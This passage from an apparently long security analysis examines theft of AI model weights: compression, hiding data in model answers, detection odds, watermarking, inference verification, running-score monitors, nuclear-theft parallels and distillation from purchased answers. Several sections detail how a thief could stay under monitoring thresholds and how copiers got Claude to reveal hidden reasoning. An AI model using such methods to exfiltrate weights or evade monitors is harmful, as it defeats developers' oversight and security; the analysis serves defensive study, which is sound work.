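Shrinking a large model already stored at 4 bits by a factor of about two looks realistic, and a factor of four is plausible if the thief can retrain it. Both are well below the factor of 11 that a developer gains by compressing text. Greenblatt's observation that text compresses better than weights therefore holds for models stored at 4 bits, though compressing the weights still offsets a good part of the developer's advantage. To be safe, a developer should calculate the cap from the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, since the file on its own servers may be several times larger.

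### Defences against compression

Brown and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on another 100 million tokens to try to make its weights harder to compress. Weights compress well partly because some groups of parameters vary together, so knowing one helps predict another. The training penalized such correlations. To get the same accuracy, a thief would then have to send a file 3–10% larger, so a ten-day theft would take 10.3 to 11 days. The researchers call the gain modest and noisy. They measured it by weight error, so its effect on a thief who retrains the model is unclear.

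Another defence keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers. Suppose one part of a model multiplies a number by 2 and the next part multiplies it by 3. The defender could change these to 4 and 1.5, and the result would still be six times the input. A thief who copied the 2 on Monday and the 1.5 on Tuesday would get three times the input instead. Real models allow similar changes to whole tables of parameters, so pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. However, Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the changes. They recovered a single layer easily but had much more difficulty with a whole model at once, so the defence might still make theft harder. They conclude that it isn't sufficient on its own.

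They recommend watermarking as the most promising of their defences. The developer makes tiny changes to selected parameters that together encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre where that copy was running. Adding the mark to one layer takes about a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Someone who later found the stolen weights could tell when and where they were stolen.

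A watermark doesn't slow the theft, and it helps only if someone can examine the stolen weights, which a government running them in secret would not let the developer do. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark deliberately. Their test also used far less training than their attack, which needed about 800 times as many tokens to repair Qwen2-1.5B. Heavy compression might also damage the watermark before the retraining began.

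Compressing the weights may reveal the theft, because it takes computing power on servers that normally do little except answer questions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a defender might detect this. Dadgarnia and colleagues' method, for example, needs extra memory of two to five times the size of the weights being compressed, though it can process them in portions. Unlike a watermark, an alarm on unusual computing could stop a theft before most of the data had left.

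### Compression and concentrated nuclear material

Compressing weights is somewhat like reprocessing spent fuel, because both make a bulky object much smaller while keeping most of what a thief wants. But a thief can compress weights before moving them, which they can't do with fuel. Compression is also done in software, so once one group has worked out a method, others can easily use it.

Reprocessing removes only unwanted material, whereas lossy compression discards part of the model. The thief can restore some of what was lost later with public text and computing power, but someone who had stolen too little plutonium would have no comparable way to make up the shortage. Weights also have no critical mass. Too little plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction at all, while a model stored in too few bits gets gradually worse, and a thief may be content with a version that the developer would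 never sell.

Research also keeps reducing how many bits a model needs, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little. When Llama-3.1-70B is compressed to about 2 bits per parameter with GPTQ, a method published in 2023, it averages 57.4 on the five tests used by Dadgarnia and colleagues. With their own 2026 method it averages 75.6, compared with 79.0 for the uncompressed model. A developer who bases a cap on today's compression methods would have to review it as those methods improve, even if the model and its traffic stayed the same.

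## Can a thief succeed by sending the weights slowly?

Every cap on outgoing data leaves room for the model's answers to customers, and a patient thief can hide stolen data among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sorts thefts into three categories by speed.

- A fast theft ends before anyone can respond. For example, a thief who controls 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model that is 100 MB per server, which takes 13 minutes at 1 Mbit/s.
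- An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, so security staff have time to notice it and perhaps stop it.
- A slow theft lasts months or years, by which time newer models may have made the stolen one worth little.

A low enough cap on the data leaving the whole building rules out a fast theft. A thief can send less each day so that staff have less to notice, but the theft then takes longer, which gives staff more days to discover the break-in by some other means.

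### A formula for the time and the risk

Brown and colleagues put numbers on this choice. Their thief controls the inference servers but cannot carry anything out by hand. The developer checks that everything leaving looks like an ordinary answer, so the thief opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The theft then takes

days = compressed size in bits ÷ (bits per user per day × accounts × usable share)

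The usable share is the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. If staff have the same probability *p* of discovering the theft on each day, then

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^days

Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which is 3.6 TB or 28.8 trillion bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, and each receives 240,000 bits of text a day, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. The thief can therefore extract 4.8 billion bits (600 MB) a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size cuts this to 188 days. If the probability of detection is 0.1% a day, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

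The table applies the two formulas to the paper's four patterns of use, described earlier, in which each adds something to the one before.

| Each user receives per day | Days at full size | Chance of success | Days at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 0.25% | 188 | 83% |
| Plus one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.19 (4.4 hours) | 99.98% |
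| Plus 30 minutes of video | 0.16 (3.7 hours) | 99.98% | 0.005 (7 minutes) | over 99.99% |

In the text-only case, the thief's 600 MB is 0.02% of the 3 TB that the service sends to its 100 million users each day. A cap set at the level of legitimate traffic would not slow this thief. The cap still matters because without it the thief might find a way to send the file in bulk instead of hiding it in answers.

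### Which numbers are guesses

Brown and colleagues call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates for a model similar to GPT-4. They assume that a thief could control up to 0.2% of daily users before the activity became easy to detect. They base the share of output that can carry hidden data on research that could hide up to 5 bits in a word of text, which takes up about 40 bits as plain characters. They round this share to a tenth and, for simplicity, also use it for images and sound, which may be able to hide more.

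The assumed compression also favors the thief. At 1/32 of the 16-bit size, each parameter takes half a bit, and there is only weak evidence that large models still work at that level. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time. At 2.13 bits, a level at which trillion-parameter models have kept most of their ability, it would take 799 days and succeed 45% of the time.

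The daily detection probability is the least certain input. Brown and colleagues call it "highly situational" and chose a low value because they expect thieves to adjust their activity to avoid notice. The next table varies only this number.

| Daily chance of detection | Text, full size (6,000 days) | Text, 1/32 size (188 days) | Text and images, 1/32 size (3.7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 55% | 98% | 99.96% |
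| 0.1% | 0.25% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | practically zero | 15% | 96% |
| 5% | practically zero | 0.007% | 83% |

So the 83% depends more on the assumed quality of the developer's monitoring than on the size of the file. To keep the thief's chance below 5%, the developer would need about a 1.6% chance of detecting the theft each day in the compressed text case. With images on the same link, it would need about a 56% chance, which seems unrealistic against a thief who is trying to hide. Moving images off the capped link would probably help more than better monitoring.

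The second formula also assumes that each day brings a new chance of discovering the theft. But a thief who has gone unnoticed for a month may have found a method that the developer's tools cannot detect, and a long delay doesn't protect the weights from such a thief. If half of all thieves had such a method, half would succeed even in a theft lasting 6,000 days, regardless of the average daily probability of detection.

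### How speed changes the risk

In these formulas, sending more data each day never makes detection more likely, so the thief should always go as fast as possible. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It can be removed by letting the daily risk depend on the amount sent. As long as the daily risk is small, the risk over the whole theft is roughly

total risk = daily risk × (file size ÷ amount sent per day)

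and the chance of success is about e^(−total risk).

Suppose first that the thief's daily risk is proportional to the amount sent that day. Doubling the speed then doubles the daily risk but halves the number of days, so the total risk stays the same and sending the weights slowly doesn't help.

Sending the weights slowly helps the thief if large transfers are disproportionately easy to detect, for example because small ones are hard to distinguish from normal variation in traffic. But a slower theft also allows more time for discovery by means unrelated to volume. For example, an engineer might find the thief's software during routine maintenance. When both risks are present, the speed least likely to get the thief caught is somewhere between the fastest and the slowest.

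In an example with invented numbers, a thief has to send 3.6 TB of weights reduced to 1/32 of their size, or 112.5 GB. The thief faces a fixed detection risk of 0.1% a day, plus a volume-based risk that is 0.1% a day at 600 MB a day and quadruples each time the daily volume doubles.

| Amount sent per day | Days | Daily risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MB | 375 | 0.125% | 63% |
| 600 MB | 188 | 0.2% | 69% |
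| 1,200 MB | 94 | 0.5% | 63% |

Sending at half the best speed raises this thief's risk of being caught as much as sending at twice that speed. A developer can raise the fixed risk through ordinary security work, such as inspecting the software on its servers. To raise the risk from volume, the developer needs a way to tell a normal answer from one with data hidden in it.

### Checking answers by running the model again

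*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) made an early proposal to have a small language model read all outgoing text and measure how surprising it was. Weights written out as text would look nothing like normal language, so the filter would block or flag them. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If the developer let 100 MB of flagged text through each day, a thief who relied on that allowance would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB. However, a skilled thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

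Inference verification is a stricter test, because it checks whether this particular model would have written this particular answer. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The same model, given the same question and seed, should therefore write almost exactly the same answer again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes three steps:

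1. A server between the model and its users records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random and recomputes the answers.
3. The trusted machine flags tokens that the model would not have chosen, and security staff investigate serious discrepancies.

Checking an answer takes less time than writing it because the trusted machine already has the full text and can process all the tokens together, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as producing them one by one. The machine also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99% probability.

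The recomputed answer does not always match, even when nobody has tampered with the server. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips may use a different order each time. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks. The checker has to accept differences that rounding could cause, and a thief can hide data only in differences the checker accepts.

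If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some point in the answer, the thief can leak at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. The researchers estimate that rounding leaves more than one acceptable token at about 2% of points. With two acceptable tokens at each of those points, an answer could carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 17 bits if the thief could choose freely from the whole vocabulary.

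### How well verification worked in tests

The researchers tested the method on four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left less than 0.5% of the channel usable for hidden data, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

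The factor of 200 is relative to a thief who can fill every answer entirely with stolen data, which even a crude filter would notice. The thief in Brown and colleagues' calculation already uses only a tenth of each answer. Reducing that share to 0.5% would make the theft 20 times longer, from 188 days to 3,750, and lower the chance of success from 83% to about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure the usable share slightly differently, but the 0.5% is an upper limit, and the researchers expect a real thief to achieve much less.

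The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%, while the body gives 10⁻²%, or one token in 10,000. About 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one wrongly flagged token at the higher rate, compared with about 5% at the lower rate. The lower rate is probably correct, because the paper's graphs show false positives in per cent. That rate counts only tokens classed as "dangerous", the most serious of the checker's three classes. In the main results, up to another 0.5% of tokens could fall into the middle class, "suspicious".

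A thief may also be able to hide more data in the output of a busy commercial service than these tests suggest. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a tree. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions of it accept a wider range of tokens, which could leave more room for hidden data.

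The method depends on several assumptions about what the thief cannot do:

- The thief has not compromised the trusted machine. That machine also holds the weights, so it must not become another way out. The developer could limit its outgoing data to little more than a verdict on each answer.
- The log contains every message that left, exactly as it left, and the thief cannot alter it afterwards.
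- The thief cannot predict which answers the machine will check.
- The thief cannot influence the random numbers that the model uses.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.

Verification therefore has much the same weakness as the cap. Both largely stop an intruder who controls only the inference servers, but one who also controls the equipment outside them can defeat both. Verification also doesn't help if the model reveals the weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted machine would then produce the same answer.

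### Adding up weak evidence

A careful thief may never send an answer that looks suspicious by itself. The 2025 paper left it to developers to decide how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows why this is difficult by testing a simple policy that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Over 250 answers, the policy flagged 98–100% of honest streams and missed one kind of attack completely.

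(These results also support the lower false-positive rate. In one comparison, 98.4% of honest streams from Llama-3.2-3B set off the alarm, which corresponds to roughly one token in 13,000. If the rate had been 1%, essentially every stream would have done so.)

Their alternative keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The monitor could double the score after an answer with that mismatch and multiply it by 8/9 after an answer without one. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is

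0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If a thief's hidden data raised the share of mismatches to 20%, the score would typically grow by about 4.5% per answer and reach 200 after about 120 answers. No single answer would have looked unusual.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when the score reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting that high on honest traffic, however long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated the honest mismatch rate, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

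The score never reached 200 on honest traffic from any of the four models tested. It detected every thief who did not know the model's random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who did know them could imitate normal variation much better, and on two of the models such thefts almost always went undetected for all 250 answers.

The undetected thefts were very slow, leaking no more than a few hundredths of a bit per token. A service that sends out 1 TB of plain text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who could use every answer would extract about 0.94 GB a day and need about 1,070 days for 1 TB. That may be slow enough to protect the weights, though the researchers point out that small secrets would still be exposed, as they are under a cap.

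A theft of 1 TB at that rate would also take nearly a trillion answers of the length used in the tests, so a theft that goes undetected for 250 answers could still be caught later. Longer monitoring helps only if the theft raises the score. The researchers estimated the honest mismatch rate from 125 answers per model and added a safety margin, and a thief who stays within that margin might never set off the alarm. More honest answers would allow a narrower margin, but the developer would have to collect them before any break-in, because otherwise the theft would be counted as part of the normal rate. The developer would also have to collect new answers after changing the model or hardware.

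### Theft in small amounts from nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have the same problem with losses too small to stand out. The best-known case is that of Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, record that an employee stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% there between May and September 1992. (The NIS are the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.)

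Smirnov explained how he did it in a 1996 interview for the American television series Frontline, titled *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong). The plant accepted "irretrievable losses" of around 3% from spills and other waste. He worked neatly and lost less than that, so he could take about 1% a month without creating an unusual shortfall. The exits had no radiation detectors, and he carried out roughly 60 grams at a time until he had 1,538 grams. According to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, his duties included both weighing the uranium and accounting for it. The IAEA recommends dividing work to prevent one person from holding both duties.

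The accounting system never caught him. In October 1992, police at Podolsk station arrested some of his neighbours on suspicion of stealing batteries. He happened to be standing with them, and the police searched his bag too.

His uranium contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, one-eighteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. At the same pace, he would have needed five to eight years to steal enough for a bomb. The minimum amount needed for a bomb protected the material here much as file size is supposed to protect weights, by making the theft take a long time.

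The same percentage error can conceal a far larger theft at a larger plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the error is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. If staff take an inventory every month, they measure about 667 kg each time, with an error of about 6.7 kg. A thief could take 8 kg in a year by removing about 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of that error.

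Adding up the monthly results helps, as it does with the score for model answers, because random errors partly cancel. After 12 months the total error would be about 23 kg (6.7 × √12). If the error came from one badly adjusted instrument, the monthly errors would all be in the same direction and would still total 80 kg. In either case the missing 8 kg would not stand out from the error, and the plant would have to rely on guards and exit monitors.

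Smirnov hid his theft within the losses his plant accepted, and someone stealing weights could similarly hide data within tolerated rounding differences. Neither operator can reduce the tolerance to zero without constant false alarms. But a developer can keep the log of answers and check it again later with a better test. At 1 TB of text a day, a year's log takes up 365 TB, which a large company can easily store. The log could partly substitute for the nuclear inventory, since it might reveal a theft after the data had left.

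In most of the nuclear thefts that Potter and Sokova describe from 1992 to 1995, the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents. Someone who steals weights to run them needs no buyer, so the developer loses that chance to discover the theft. Potter and Sokova also warn that the known cases are probably unrepresentative, because the most skilful smugglers are the least likely to appear in the records.

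### What part of a model is worth

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole, so they count a theft discovered before it is complete as a failure. This would be a poor assumption for uranium, because small amounts add up. Potter and Sokova list 2.7 kg of 87.7% enriched uranium that police found in Prague in 1994, and about 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium that went missing from an institute in Sukhumi, Georgia. Together with the uranium Smirnov stole, these lots contain about 5.5 kg of uranium-235, more than a fifth of a significant quantity. Someone who obtained all three could combine them and wait years for the rest.

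A thief cannot combine pieces of different models, as they could plutonium from different sources, though two thieves stealing the same version could divide the work. If staff stop the theft after 90% of the file has left, they may have prevented most of the harm, whereas a thief with 90% of the plutonium for a bomb needs only the remaining 10%, which can come from any source.

It is unclear how useful that 90% would be. Retraining can repair much of the damage from compression, but Brown and colleagues kept every parameter in a coarser form and did not test files with large parts missing. The thief needs only the smallest version that works, so a developer who measures progress against the original file could think a theft was far from complete when the thief already had enough.

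If a developer replaces its model during a slow theft, the thief may have to start again or carry on stealing an outdated model. DeepSeek's releases are public, but they show how often this might happen. A preview of V4 Pro appeared in April 2026 and a new version in August, so a 188-day theft that began with the preview would have been less than two-thirds complete when the new version arrived.

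Replacing the weights stops a slow theft only if the old version disappears. Developers often keep older models running for customers who depend on them, and a thief inside the network might have saved a copy elsewhere. The new version may also be a small update of the old one, so the thief could bring the stolen part up to date by sending only the compressed differences. Developers could instead regularly transform the weights so that pieces from different days don't match, but this is not a reliable substitute because researchers have defeated such defences in tests.

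For a developer who does remove old versions, the replacement schedule gives a target for monitoring. A thief has to send the smallest useful file before the model is replaced, so

highest safe leak per day = smallest useful file ÷ days until replacement

A model with as many parameters as Kimi K3 would take up about 403 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter. If the developer replaced the model every 120 days, keeping undetected leaks below about 3.4 GB a day would prevent a thief from getting the whole file before the next replacement. At the 0.94 GB a day calculated above for the slowest thefts, the theft would take about 430 days.

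## Can a smaller model carry away most of the capability?

The smallest useful file can be a separate model rather than a compressed version of the flagship. Many developers also run smaller models that do much of the same work, and a thief can make another by distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If a cap on outbound data makes a 2 TB file take 30 days to transfer, a 30 GB file takes about eleven hours.

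A thief could steal a small model that the developer has already made, or train one on the large model's answers inside the developer's data centre and then send it out. A competitor could also buy answers as an ordinary customer and train a small model elsewhere, without breaking in.

### Stealing the developer's own small model

DeepSeek's V4 Pro takes up 893 GB and its V4 Flash 167 GB, so Flash could be uploaded 5.3 times as fast over the same link. The real gap is probably wider, because customers use cheaper models more heavily and the upload limit has to allow for the extra text. Greenblatt conceded in his post for Redwood Research that upload limits might be "notably less effective or more costly" for weaker models.

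The table combines DeepSeek's file sizes with the 6.3 TB a day estimated earlier for Google's API. It assumes the strongest model writes a tenth of the text and the small model the rest.

| Model | File size | Outgoing text per day | Time to steal | Time if answers compress to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 893 GB | 0.63 TB | 34 hours | 16 days |
| Small model | 167 GB | 5.67 TB | 42 minutes | 8 hours |

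The small model's weights would leave 48 times as fast as the flagship's, more because of its heavier traffic than its smaller file. The calculation combines one company's file sizes with another's traffic, so the exact factor means little, but any developer with a popular cheap model faces both effects. If the two models share a link, its cap would have to allow the full 6.3 TB a day. The flagship's weights could then leave in 3.4 hours, so the strongest model needs its own link.

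The capability the thief would get is harder to estimate, because file size is a poor guide to it. The next table compares four older, uncompressed models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 31 GB | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 56.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 93 GB | 67.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.6 billion | 15 GB | 70.5 |

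On MMLU, Qwen2-1.5B matches a model ten times its size, and Qwen2-7B matches one six times its size. The scores come from different research groups, so small differences between them mean nothing. Both larger models are mixtures of experts, a design Greenblatt expected to help the defender because it makes the file bigger. These scores suggest that a thief could avoid some of that extra size by moving the capability into a model without separate experts. But MMLU probably overstates the small models' capability, because it doesn't test the long reasoning at which weakened models fail first.

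Even on MMLU, Qwen2-1.5B scores 14 points below Qwen2-7B, a larger model in the same family, so a thief who took the smaller file would give up considerable capability.

A thief might also want the weak model from Greenblatt's compression scheme, because a copy sits outside the tightly capped area. The better it imitates the strong model, the fewer bits each answer takes, but the more capability a thief can easily steal. For GPT-5, Greenblatt suggested using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weak model. A developer may not need one that capable, since Rinberg and colleagues got their elevenfold compression with the public Mistral-7B. Predicting how a strong model will phrase an answer seems to take much less ability than finding the answer.

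### What happens to a cap that stays the same

Mixtral came out in December 2023 and Qwen2-7B six months later. If newer models keep needing fewer parameters for the same work, a cap set today will protect today's capability less each year. Suppose that the file needed for a fixed level of capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the theft takes

days = original days × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Two pairs of models are far too few to establish *h*, so the table shows three possible values. The developer starts with a cap of 33 GB a day, at which stealing a 1 TB model takes 30 days.

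| File size halves every | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 days | 7.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 12 months | 30 days | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| 24 months | 30 days | 21 days | 15 days |

This matters less than it appears from the table, because a fixed level of capability also becomes easier to get without theft. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. If a small model takes a year to match an old flagship, a rival developer will often have matched it sooner, and some rivals publish their weights.

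The exception is a small model that the developer distils from its own newest flagship. It may have much of the flagship's capability within weeks, well before anyone else does. Such distillation is routine, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes it as a legitimate way to reach advanced capabilities with fewer resources. A developer that does this should base the cap on the small model's file size, or accept the risk of losing that model.

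### Training a copy inside the data centre

An intruder who finds no suitable small model could try to make one on the developer's own chips. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do undetected, because it would occupy many chips for some time, and only some of a data centre's chips may be connected in a way that suits training.

A standard estimate of the work involved is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

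The table assumes each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. The student sizes and token counts are examples, and the last column assumes 100 GB can leave each day.

| Student | Training tokens | Time on 1,000 chips | File at 4 bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10 billion | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 GB | 22 minutes |
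| 30 billion | 100 billion | 12.5 hours | 15 GB | 3.6 hours |
| 300 billion | 1 trillion | 52 days | 150 GB | 1.5 days |

Greenblatt's argument holds well for the largest student, since somebody would surely ask why 1,000 chips, or 1% of a 100,000-chip data centre, had served no customers for seven weeks. The argument is much weaker for a 30-billion-parameter student, which would be ready overnight. A mixture-of-experts student would also need less time than the table shows, because only its active parameters count towards the computation. With 30 billion active parameters, the largest student would take about five days.

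The thief would not need long to generate the training text either. A large service produces 250 billion tokens a day by the earlier calculation, so ten hours of its stored answers would contain the 100 billion needed for the middle row.

Training also produces heavy traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart's treaty scheme relies on this sign, and staff who watch the internal network could look for it. If the links between groups of chips are slow, as in that scheme, the thief could use only one group. A group of 128 chips would need about four days to train the middle student.

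Greenblatt's other objection seems stronger. The intruder would have to set up a training run in someone else's data centre, and could probably steal the training code and use it elsewhere. The intruder would gain only the stolen computing time and whatever efficiency comes from access to the teacher model. He concluded that this was not clearly easier for intruders than training their own model, unless chips were extremely scarce.

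The amounts of data support him. Rinberg and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.37 bits per token, at which 100 billion tokens of the teacher's text take up about 17 GB, compared with 15 GB for the finished student. An intruder with chips elsewhere could send out the text and train the student there. This would use about the same share of the cap and avoid a suspicious training run on the developer's chips.

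Some of the likeliest thieves have limited access to chips, though. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. A national laboratory could still get 1,000 chips, but a criminal group might not be able to.

### Training a copy on purchased answers

Anyone who can buy a model's answers can collect training text without breaking in. In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic accused operators tied to the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of doing this. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the letter to 10 June, the day before a US Senate Banking Committee hearing. According to Financial Express' *28.8 mn Claude interactions, 25,000 accounts*, citing Reuters' reading of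 the letter, nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, at 2 bytes per token, the total was

28.8 million × 2,000 × 2 = 115 billion bytes, or 115 GB

That is about a seventeenth of a 2 TB weight file. Over 45 days, it averages 2.6 GB a day. Each account received only about 26 answers a day, fewer than many honest customers receive.

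By September, Anthropic had a much higher count, attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added. The table converts the September figures into amounts of text, again assuming 2,000 tokens per answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Estimated text |
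|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 604 GB |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 92 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 48 GB |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 14 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1.6 GB |

All five together would have received about 760 GB, roughly half the size of Kimi K3's file. Answers from long programming sessions could be several times longer than 2,000 tokens, which would make the total larger than some weight files. But the total makes little difference, because no cap can separate this text from the rest of the service's traffic. On Alibaba's busiest day, the text would have come to about 12 GB, or 1.2% of the traffic of a company that sends out 1 TB a day. A developer that tightened its cap enough to block this text would also turn away honest customers.

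Inference verification doesn't help either, because every answer is genuine. Some of the questions were genuine too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

These attributions come from Anthropic, which has a policy interest in making them. In the letter, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and close loopholes in chip export controls. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment and quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique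 and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

American agencies have backed the general charge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Alibaba and five other companies and wrote of "billions of tokens" extracted since 2024. At 2,000 tokens each, the letter's 28.8 million exchanges would total about 58 billion tokens, so the two accounts are compatible, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them.

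A developer has to fight this kind of copying through controls on accounts and content. Anthropic looks for networks of fake accounts, tries to trace them to one organisation to ban them together, and runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts. It also shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Withholding the full text also saves bandwidth, which is why the SL5 draft would remove the reasoning.

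Hiding a model's reasoning limits what copiers can collect, but some have found ways to recover it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the short reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

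### How far the copies fall short

*The Distillation Game* (2026) gives a small but direct measurement. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. For comparison, they also trained it on questions and final answers alone.

| Training | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
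| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions by Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions by GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On school arithmetic, the worked solutions raised the student's score by about 50 points. On the harder problems, they raised it one to five points more than training on final answers alone. Part of the arithmetic gain may come simply from learning to write out the steps, which would explain why final answers helped so little. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but still a useful amount, so Anthropic's summaries probably slow copying without preventing it.

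A narrow skill can transfer almost completely. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to copy the specialized capability of a Qwen3 model trained for mathematical reasoning. A student model trained only on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens recovered 12% of the capability. A student trained on the probabilities for every token recovered 56%, even though it learned to match them almost exactly. A student trained on text the teacher had written recovered 96%.

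This makes the defender's job harder, because written text is what a service sells. Hiding the probabilities, as many developers do, would have blocked the less effective methods but not the best one. However, the result covers only one mathematical skill, and a laboratory that wanted everything a frontier model can do would have to collect text on all of it.

Evidence about whole models is weaker, because a laboratory that distils also trains on its own data with its own methods. According to Defense One (2026), a White House memo of April 2026 told federal agencies that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the same point in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He wrote that even if DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen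 anyone demonstrate, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests.

The seven-month average lag is also consistent with distilled copies being less capable than the originals, but it doesn't measure how much distillation contributed. The lag might have been longer without distillation. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier with far less computing power.

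Anthropic is more worried about the abilities that do transfer. In its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. A student model could also become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when its training text contained little about either, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. The student did not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A copy that is clearly worse than the original at long programming tasks could therefore still be dangerous.

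### Adapters

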